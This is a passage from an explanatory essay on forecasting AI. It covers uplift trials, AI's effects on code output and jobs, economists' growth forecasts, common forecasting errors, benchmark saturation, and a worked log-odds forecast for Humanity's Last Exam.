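| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12% | 27% |
| The same forecast in people | about 9 of 76 | about 21 of 77 |
| Result | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. But the trial provides much weaker evidence about whether AI helped, because so few people in either group finished. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters had expected a ratio of 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), which is inside the interval. So the result is compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chances, as they predicted, and also with AI cutting them by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size with so few successes would miss even a threefold increase in the odds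 about a quarter of the time.

There are signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just within what chance could explain. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps follow one another and a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates had weakened the planned one.

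The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may be unable to spot these errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

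Two trials are too few to establish that people overrate AI's usefulness as reliably as they underrate its test scores, and some of the error may have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasters tended to overestimate the effects of many kinds of treatments in social science experiments. The biology trial also used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

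### More code and a little more software

Trials are small and slow, so economists also study records of ordinary work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source programmers keep their code. The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because present-day developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

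The gains shrink at every step from writing code to publishing a program. Developers who had adopted every kind of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), the widely quoted 180% rise. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

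Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide when a program is ready. They estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. Suppose a single stage of production needs code *C* and human effort *H*, both equal to 1 before AI arrives, and that the two count equally. Output is then

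output = (½ × *C*^−3 + ½ × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

where the exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If AI raises *C* to 2.8 and people work no more than before, output rises by 24%. With unlimited free code it would rise by 26%. By this reasoning, a better code-writing model would add almost nothing until AI also took over some of the reviewing, which newer tools have begun to do.

Release counts may still overstate what users gain. New apps have multiplied in the Apple and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not grown in any of the four marketplaces the economists checked. The extra apps could be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI may be more useful.

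*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one such company from the inside. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set the engineers a goal of doubling their pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally checks before merging it into the product. The company met the goal in the tenth month. Individual developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. Under the strictest controls the gain was about 50%, so AI may not account for the whole doubling.

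The company set a bold goal for AI's impact and, by its own measure, met it on time. Engineers had a reason to inflate the number their boss was counting, but he and his colleagues found little sign that they did. Pull requests got larger, and the share that engineers later had to undo stayed flat. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so its gains are better read as an upper limit than as typical. The gains were concentrated in newer code, with almost none in old code, which is broadly what METR's first trial would suggest.

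The effect looks smaller again across programmers as a whole. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) used a program that recognises AI-written code on the work of 160,097 developers and estimated that AI writes 29% of the functions (small units of a program) in American Python code. The summary published with the paper's data puts the resulting increase in code contributions at 3.6%. Critics and enthusiasts can therefore quote accurate figures that differ by a factor of 50, because the 3.6% averages over all developers, including those who hardly use AI, while the 180% is for developers who adopted all the tools.

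### Young workers' jobs

Employment data are harder to interpret, because interest rates and earlier hiring booms also affect jobs. The best-known evidence of harm is a 2025 Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. It found that after generative AI became widespread, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other workers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites it alongside several studies that make AI's effect on jobs less clear.

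Economists in Denmark found a similar fall among young workers there, but it was largely unrelated to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were directly replacing young staff, the firms that used it should have cut the most. AI could still be a cause, because a firm that doesn't use it can lose work when its customers use AI to do the job themselves. Another study found that employment in the American industries most exposed to AI has lagged since late 2022 but wages have not fallen, and a third found that the overall mix of occupations has barely changed.

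AI may be affecting people starting their careers, but the evidence so far doesn't show a large effect on jobs in general. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, and that prediction is still open. A 13% relative fall in employment for one age group in some occupations is far from unemployment on that scale, though a larger change might be expected to begin there. As with radiologists, a forecast can be roughly right about the task but wrong about how many people are employed to do it.

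### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They accept that it may transform the economy, but expect this to take decades, because a new method has to become a useful product, people have to adopt the product, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories. In their view, a rapid rise in test scores speeds up only the first of these steps.

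Hanania concedes more in his version of November 2026. He accepts that there is a long record of people wrongly saying "AI will never do X", and he thinks this makes the missing disruption "even more puzzling". Nobody would expect mediocre AI to have changed the economy, but the lack of change is harder to explain for someone who is impressed by the test results.

Revenue is the best evidence against the idea that little is happening. At the end of 2025, leading AI companies were earning nearly twice what AI Digest's respondents, a fairly optimistic group, had predicted. Customers who got nothing from the products would probably not keep paying more for them. But even if all of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning by July 2026 came from American customers, it would equal only about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy. Skeptics who predicted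 that hardly anyone would pay for AI were wrong, but those who predicted no visible change in economic growth by now have been right.

The other common reply is that large effects take time. This is reasonable, but it is also most of what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, so the two sides disagree mainly about how long. Optimists can say that AI should spread faster than electricity did, since it reaches people through devices they already own and could itself do some of the reorganising. Software offers a partial test. In one survey, over 70% of developers used AI daily in 2026, so slow adoption can't be the main reason releases have risen so much less than commits. The delay comes from the work that people still do around the AI, such as reviewing code. This counts against the view that the economy will change as soon as everybody has access, but it counts equally against the view that change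 will take decades, because AI may soon review code well.

### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists to forecast the economy, both unconditionally and assuming that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and costs no more than they do. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

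| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly productivity growth, five years to 2030 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Yearly productivity growth, five years to 2050 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2030 | 61% | about 59% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58.3% | 55% |

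(Productivity here means output that more workers or more equipment can't explain.)

In early 2025, 62.6% of adults were working or looking for work. If AI progress is slow, the economists expect that share to fall to 61.5% in 2030 and 59.2% in 2050, mainly because the population is ageing. The slow and rapid forecasts for 2050 differ by about four points, which Karger and colleagues equate to roughly 10 million lost jobs.

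The economists' forecast of 3.5% annual growth in the rapid scenario seems low for an economy in which machines do most work better than people at no greater cost. The United States averaged faster growth than that from 1951 to 1973. The economists' main reason for caution was slow adoption, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Some mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of power and chips. They were also very uncertain, giving a median range of 1% to 7% for the late 2040s. Specialists from AI companies and policy institutes gave a median forecast of 5.3%.

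Published estimates of AI's effect vary even more. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because it can do few valuable tasks reliably. Other economists arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 points from different assumptions about how many tasks firms could profitably automate. Estimates based on the abilities of older models may need revising as capabilities improve, and so may the survey's scenarios. By the time the survey closed, METR estimated that AI could already complete about half of the day-long programming tasks in its tests, although those are tidier than most paid jobs.

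Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about AI and the long-run economy is about what very capable AI would do to growth and jobs. Doubt that AI will get much better, which people often assume is why economists expect little from it, explains only a small part. The 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern. Asked to suppose that AI did better than people at month-long research projects, AI specialists and superforecasters gave similar chances of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, 20.5% and 18%. But when they supposed that the acceleration had already happened, the median superforecaster put the chance of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a single year, below 0.5%, while the median specialist put each above 18%.

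Skeptics have done better on economic impact than on capability, but predicting little change was also more likely to be right about the economy. The US economy grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted roughly that rate by assuming growth would continue as before. Growth through 2030 will not be a very precise test either. Five years at 3.3% instead of 2.5% would leave the economy only about 4% larger, and an ordinary recession could hide a difference of that size.

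## Why forecasts of AI go wrong, and how to forecast a milestone

Predicting little change has worked well for economic growth and badly for AI test scores, so forecasters can't improve just by becoming more or less cautious. They need to look for the specific mistakes behind wrong forecasts. Researchers have measured some of these mistakes, but the only evidence for others is examples, usually picked after the results were known.

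### Ranges that are too narrow

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked them to give a range for each answer that they were 90% sure would contain the true value. One question was what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

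About 90% of a calibrated group's ranges should contain the right answers. But in *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) points out that no possible result for the contest lies inside more than half of readers' ranges. He therefore knew two years before the answer that at least half of the readers would be wrong, although anyone could have made sure of being right by answering "0 to 100". He found similar overconfidence on the other questions.

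This is the best-measured of the mistakes because the results are already available and undisputed. An awkward interface can't explain it either, although one could partly explain it at Hypermind. But not everyone makes it. AI Digest's respondents gave 80% ranges for 2025 that contained 81% of the results, and by Alexander's count the researchers surveyed in 2016 were wrong only once at 90% confidence.

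People probably build a range by starting from their best guess and imagining what could push the result up or down, so the range leaves out whatever they fail to imagine. The available evidence can also be too narrow. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's biological anchors report cited studies in which the computation needed for a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months, an efficiency gain of between 26% and 90% a year. Epoch AI later estimated the gain for AI at about 200% a year, so even a range that covered all of her evidence would have missed it.

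Forecasters can correct for overconfidence using their own records. If only half of someone's past 90% ranges contained the result, those ranges were really 50% ranges. On a bell curve, the middle 90% is about 2.4 times as wide as the middle 50%, so their next 90% range should be wider by about that factor than the one they would otherwise give.

### Underestimating exponential growth

In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 459 students at Swiss universities how many cases a country in an epidemic would have in 30 days if it had 974 now and the number grew by 26% a day (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020).

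The correct answer is about 1 million. The median student who saw this version said 15,000, and 90% of answers were too low. Adding 26% of the original 974 every day would give about 8,600, so the median answer was much closer to the result of linear growth than to the correct answer.

Other students saw the same growth rate expressed as a doubling time of three days. Their median answer was 256,000, which was still too low but much closer. When the question was how long it would take to reach 1 million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which was correct.

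Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans underestimated the growth of real coronavirus cases over the previous five days by 45.7% (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). In another experiment, the researchers told participants that cases were doubling every three days and asked them to predict the number 15 days later. Participants who estimated in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number. Earlier studies had found the same bias among people who are good at mathematics.

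The corrections are easy to apply to METR's time horizon. If the horizon is one hour at the start of the year and doubles every four months, it reaches two hours after four months, four hours after eight months and eight hours by the end of the year. Writing down these values takes a few seconds and shows how low a year-end forecast of two hours is.

The idea that this bias explains the underestimates of AI is only a conjecture, though. The students could take the growth rate as given, but AI forecasters also have to decide whether growth will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel asked for a date, the format that worked well in Switzerland, and the public still expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours only in 2037. Doubt that the trend would last seems a more likely cause than trouble with the arithmetic.

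### Guessing where the curve will bend

Doubting that a trend will last is reasonable in principle. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticizes people who answer every rising AI graph with "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-shaped curves that start exponentially and then flatten). The slogan is technically true, as the essay concedes, but it doesn't specify when a trend will flatten.

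*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons and dates its steepest point, where such a curve is halfway to its maximum, to 6 June 2025. Two months later, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR used at the time, so the curve implies a maximum of no more than about four and a half hours.

The paper is dated February 2026. That month, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the figure for the previous leader, which was only two months older. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half. Raising the curve's maximum by the same proportion gives about seven hours, well short of 12.

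Ge and colleagues wanted to show that a plateau fitted the data about as well as continued exponential growth, not to make a firm forecast. On past data their curve did much better, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. They admit that the comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise this error and METR did not. The episode is a good reason not to choose a curve by how closely it fits past data.

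They also tried a more complicated model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. Its forecast matched METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then flattened, but by then actual progress was much faster than that trend.

The discussion under *All exponentials are eventually S-curves* sensibly suggests that anyone who expects a curve to bend should state its midpoint and maximum, preferably with error bars. Ge and colleagues' curve can be checked because they gave a midpoint. No result could have disproved the forecast "It will level off eventually."

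### Anchoring on the current score

People who are given a number tend to start from it and adjust too little, and some of AI Digest's respondents seem to have done this. Epoch AI noticed that several of the forecasts of slower progress on SWE-bench Verified started from the 55% on the survey page, although OpenAI had by then announced 71.7% for o3. The revenue forecasts started from a four-month-old figure.

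This is weaker evidence than an experiment that showed respondents different current scores at random. Respondents who see a newer score also have better information, and should change their forecasts. When OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the FrontierMath record by 22 points, the median forecast rose by about 40, so respondents had revised their view of the pace of progress as well as their starting point. The case for anchoring in AI forecasts therefore still rests partly on conjecture.

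The obvious correction is to look for the newest score before forecasting, including any announced for unreleased models. It also helps to write down how much the score changed over the past year before considering how hard the remaining questions look, and to check the highest possible score. On RE-Bench, the test of machine learning research, some respondents forecast an average above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the maximum.

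### Explanations that nobody has tested

Some forecasters infer a limit from how a system works, as LeCun did with the object on the table. Such arguments always also depend on an assumption about what the method cannot produce, and often the only way to test that assumption is to build the system.

People who expected fast progress have also been wrong about which methods would produce it. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in his own defence that Yudkowsky had expected someone to find a revolutionary "key" to AI. Neither man expected larger neural networks to achieve so much.

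The poor reputation of arguments that AI can't do something rests on examples, because nobody has counted how often these arguments fail, and their failures are more memorable than their successes. A useful check is to apply the argument to something AI can already do. If it would have ruled that out too, it doesn't help predict what AI will do next.

Redefining a task after AI has done it is harder to judge. People can believe that a high score would require reasoning, then put it down to practice once AI achieves it, and sometimes the later view is correct. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, gave good reasons to think less of the test. Optimists redefine things too, as Amodei did when he applied his prediction about 90% of code to his own company. Measuring this habit would require asking the same people before and after a result what it would show, and there seems to be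 no such study for AI. Forecasters can guard against it by writing down in advance what they will count as success, as Brooks did when he ruled out remote help for driverless taxis.

Mistaking a task for a whole job leads to optimism about AI's impact. Hinton made this mistake with radiologists. Epoch AI warns against making it with RE-Bench, whose tasks give quick feedback and seldom involve several things happening at once, unlike AI research on millions of lines of code. The same confusion can make people too skeptical if they see that a job still exists and conclude that AI can't do its main task. METR's trial and the biology trial showed that forecasters overestimated AI's usefulness, but neither tested whether this confusion was the reason. Forecasters can guard against it with little effort by listing the job's other tasks and the rough share of working time each takes.

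Incentives are the most popular explanation for bad forecasts and the least measured. Company leaders and critics can have money at stake. Professional forecasters have a less obvious incentive to avoid embarrassment, and if their model gives a date that looks foolish, they can adjust an uncertain input until it looks respectable. Such incentives are a reason to give a forecast less weight, whichever side it comes from, but they aren't evidence that the opposite will happen. A forecast deserves more weight if the person making it stands to lose something by being wrong.

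### Why "no" looks safe when a benchmark is new

People who write a hard benchmark usually try their questions on current AI systems and keep the ones the systems fail, much as Marcus and Davis did with GPT-3. The practice makes sense, since a test every model passes is useless, but it makes AI look weaker than it is.

Suppose a model always solves a third of the candidate questions, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. It gets 50% of the pool right. The test writers try each question on it once and discard the ones it solves. Of the remaining questions, two-thirds are ones it never solves and one-third are ones it solves half the time. The same model will score 17% on the finished test, though its ability hasn't changed. A rival model with equal ability but different weaknesses will probably score higher, because nobody filtered the questions against it.

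The writers also need people who can check the answers, so their questions tend to be too hard for current models but within experts' ability. When a new model reaches expert level, it may solve a large share of them at once.

Developers then train their models toward the test, because a low score leaves room to show improvement. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic often put SWE-bench Verified first when it announced a model, and some people at AI companies have the job of raising the score. Training a model on similar problems raises its score even without leaked answers.

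*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions. This fits the idea that developers learn the type of problem, but the study can't show what caused the saturation.

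Nor does "highly saturated" mean that AI has almost a perfect score. Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical uncertainty in their scores:

saturation index = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. To stop very large tests from dominating, the index treats a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. A 500-question test on which the top five models score between 73% and 80% therefore counts as highly saturated, but it would fall far below that level if the index used the full number of questions. Using the full number for every benchmark would put more than four-fifths of them in a different category, though their order would stay much the same. The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore a rough guide to how soon a test stops separating the best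 models, but a poor guide to when AI will master it.

An Epoch AI employee gives a simpler estimate in the organization's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*: most benchmarks now last for months, and really good ones for a year or two. This estimate is an impression, but it agrees with the record of FrontierMath Tier 4.

Together, the two effects explain why it is so tempting, on the day a test launches, to predict that AI systems won't reach a high score. The best score is close to zero partly because the question writers made it so, and they can explain why each question is hard. A prediction that no system will reach 50% by next month is nearly always right. The same prediction about a date two years away relies on the same evidence, but developers will have had two years to work on the test.

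### Extrapolating in log-odds

Because percentage scores rise unevenly even when ability grows steadily, a straight line through them is a poor way to extend a trend. Log-odds remove most of the unevenness. If *p* is the score as a fraction, then

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A score of 5% has log-odds of −2.9, a score of 50% has 0, and a score of 95% has +2.9, so going from 5% to 50% is the same distance as going from 50% to 95%. In the formula given earlier for benchmark scores, the log-odds equal the gap between a model's ability and a problem's difficulty. If a test's problems are equally hard and ability grows steadily, the log-odds therefore rise in a straight line.

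The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in late March 2026 to 30.16% on 24 July. In log-odds, it rose from −5.29 to −0.84, or about 1.11 a month. At that rate, the log-odds would rise another 1.50 in the 41 days to 3 September and reach 0.66, which is a score of 66%.

| Method | Forecast for 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| Same gain per month in percentage points | 40% |
| Same gain per month in log-odds | 66% |
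| Same doubling time | 120%, which is impossible |
| Measured with ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |

The log-odds forecast also doesn't depend much on the starting score, which is hard to measure when models solve almost nothing. If the first score had been 0.25% instead of 0.5%, the forecast would have been 71%. But examples that work are easy to find once the result is known, and this one has only two data points and holds only for the Standard harness.

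Extrapolating log-odds would have failed on ARC-AGI-2. In spring 2025 the best scores were flat at around 3%, so extrapolating them would have given about 3% for February 2026, when the actual score was 84.6%. Even a forecaster who read those scores as a rise from 2% to 3% over two months would have predicted only 17%. Log-odds help forecasters extend an existing trend but not predict when a new one will start.

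Progress on other benchmarks can help set the range of a forecast. On the first ARC test, scores rose from GPT-4o's 5% in May 2024 to o3's 75.7% in December, or 0.58 a month in log-odds. Starting from 3% on ARC-AGI-2, nine months at the same pace would have given 85%. The near-perfect match with the actual score is luck, and nobody in spring 2025 had a strong reason to make 85% the central forecast. But the figures were public, and it would have been an excellent upper end for the range.

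| Benchmark | Period | Gain per month in log-odds | Time from 5% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 to September 2026 | 0.12 | 42 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 to end of 2025 | 0.13 | 38 months |
| MATH | August 2021 to June 2024 | 0.14 | 36 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 to September 2026 | 0.47 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 to February 2026 | 0.58 | 9 months |
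| ARC-AGI-3 | March to September 2026 | 1.1 | 5 months |

The fastest pace is about nine times the slowest, which alone justifies wide ranges. The table probably overstates AI progress, because it includes well-known tests on which scores rose a lot and leaves out tests on which scores are still near zero. Part of the rise on FrontierMath also came from Epoch AI's corrections.

### A forecast for Humanity's Last Exam

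A milestone forecast should start by specifying how it will be resolved. "AI will score 90% on Humanity's Last Exam" leaves open which version of the exam counts, whether the model may search the web, and whether a company's own report is enough. A forecast should also specify what happens if nobody runs the test. In practice, a question about the best score is settled by the best score that somebody measured and published. AI Digest's RE-Bench question resolved at 1.13 based on one model's results on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

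A test can also become too easy to be useful before a forecast's deadline. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved over 80% of METR's tasks, which left the upper limit of its time horizon very uncertain. The post adds that the model had maxed out the tests Anthropic used to rule out a higher risk category, so the company instead surveyed 16 of its researchers about whether Claude could replace an entry-level colleague. They said no, which may well have been correct, but their answers could not have settled a bet on a test score.

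The next step is to check how long similar tests have lasted. Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, and by the podcast's rule of thumb it should be nearly finished. The best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026, so the test has already lasted longer than most.

Then comes the extrapolation:

- early 2025: ln(0.134 ÷ 0.866) = −1.87
- September 2026: ln(0.614 ÷ 0.386) = 0.46
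- pace: 2.33 ÷ 19 months = 0.123 a month
- target of 90%: ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.20
- remaining time: (2.20 − 0.46) ÷ 0.123 = about 14 months

This puts the milestone at about the end of 2027. Progress has slowed recently, though. The score was 48% in February 2026, and at the pace since then, the milestone would come in the middle of 2028. Some of the slowdown could come from differences in how companies ran the exam, so neither date deserves much confidence.

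The range should be wider on the side of fast progress, because most benchmark forecasts that missed underestimated progress. At the pace of FrontierMath Tier 4, the score would rise from 61.4% to 90% in less than four months, by January 2027. That is unlikely on an exam where scores have risen slowly so far, but forecasters also thought a score of 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely. A reasonable forecast might give it a 5% or 10% chance.

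Faulty questions could prevent models from reaching the milestone, because a model that answers correctly loses the point when the official answer is wrong. If more than 10% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect expert would score below 90%, and a model could reach 90% only by repeating some of the errors. Experts wrote the questions at the edge of their fields, where few other people can spot a mistake. More than 10% of the problems in both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were faulty, so a similar rate here would not be surprising.

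Even a lower error rate in the answer key delays the forecast date. If 8% of the key's answers are wrong, the highest honest score is 92%, so 90% is close to the maximum. Measuring progress as a share of 92% and extrapolating in log-odds moves the forecast date for reaching 90% from the end of 2027 to autumn 2028.

A rough estimate of the maximum score is the share of questions that at least one model has answered correctly. Epoch AI calculated this share for SWE-bench Verified and got 87%. The true maximum could be higher, because some sound problems may still be unsolved, or lower, because models can memorise faulty answers.

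Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that errors in the exam's answer key make a score of 90% impossible. If the key is sound, the chance of a 90% score by the end of 2027 is 50%. The overall chance is then ⅔ × 50%, or about 33%, so "no" is the better bet even though AI may by then be able to answer the questions correctly. The organisers could also correct the exam, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, so the forecast's terms have to name the version.

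### Forecasting impact separately

A forecast about AI's impact needs its own probability, separate from the one for the capability, and it needs to allow for a delay between the two. For example, a forecaster might be estimating whether AI will double the number of finished programs that developers release by the end of 2029. Using invented numbers, the forecaster might give a 60% chance that AI can review code reliably by the end of 2027, and a 25% chance that releases would then double within two years. Multiplying the two gives 15%, plus a little for the possibility that releases double without reliable review. A forecaster can therefore be almost sure about the capability and still doubt that releases will double.

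There is little evidence on how long a delay to assume between an AI capability and its real-world effects. The records of radiologists' jobs and software releases suggest a long delay for employment and economic output. For sales, a long delay has been a bad assumption. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies' revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025, while many of AI Digest's respondents had expected it to double or triple. Epoch AI suspects that respondents forecast real-world effects less accurately partly because they had less data to extrapolate from, and it recommends collecting more.

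### When a skeptical forecast is the right one

"No" is a good forecast when success requires many things to go right. If a milestone has six independent requirements and AI has a 90% chance of meeting each by the deadline, the chance of meeting all six is 53%. One better model may meet several requirements at once, which raises that chance, but a single requirement that depends on robotics can delay the whole milestone. "No" is also a good forecast when a system must work nearly every time, or when few people have a reason to attempt the task, as with Angry Birds.

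A short deadline is another good reason to answer with a confident "no". Suppose the best score on a new benchmark is 3% and the question is whether any system will reach 50%. That takes a rise of 3.5 in log-odds. Reaching 50% within three months would require a rise of almost 1.2 a month, slightly faster than any of the six benchmarks in the table above, so a confident "no" is justified. Reaching it within a year would require only 0.29 a month, and three of the six rose faster than that, so a "no" has about an even chance of being right.
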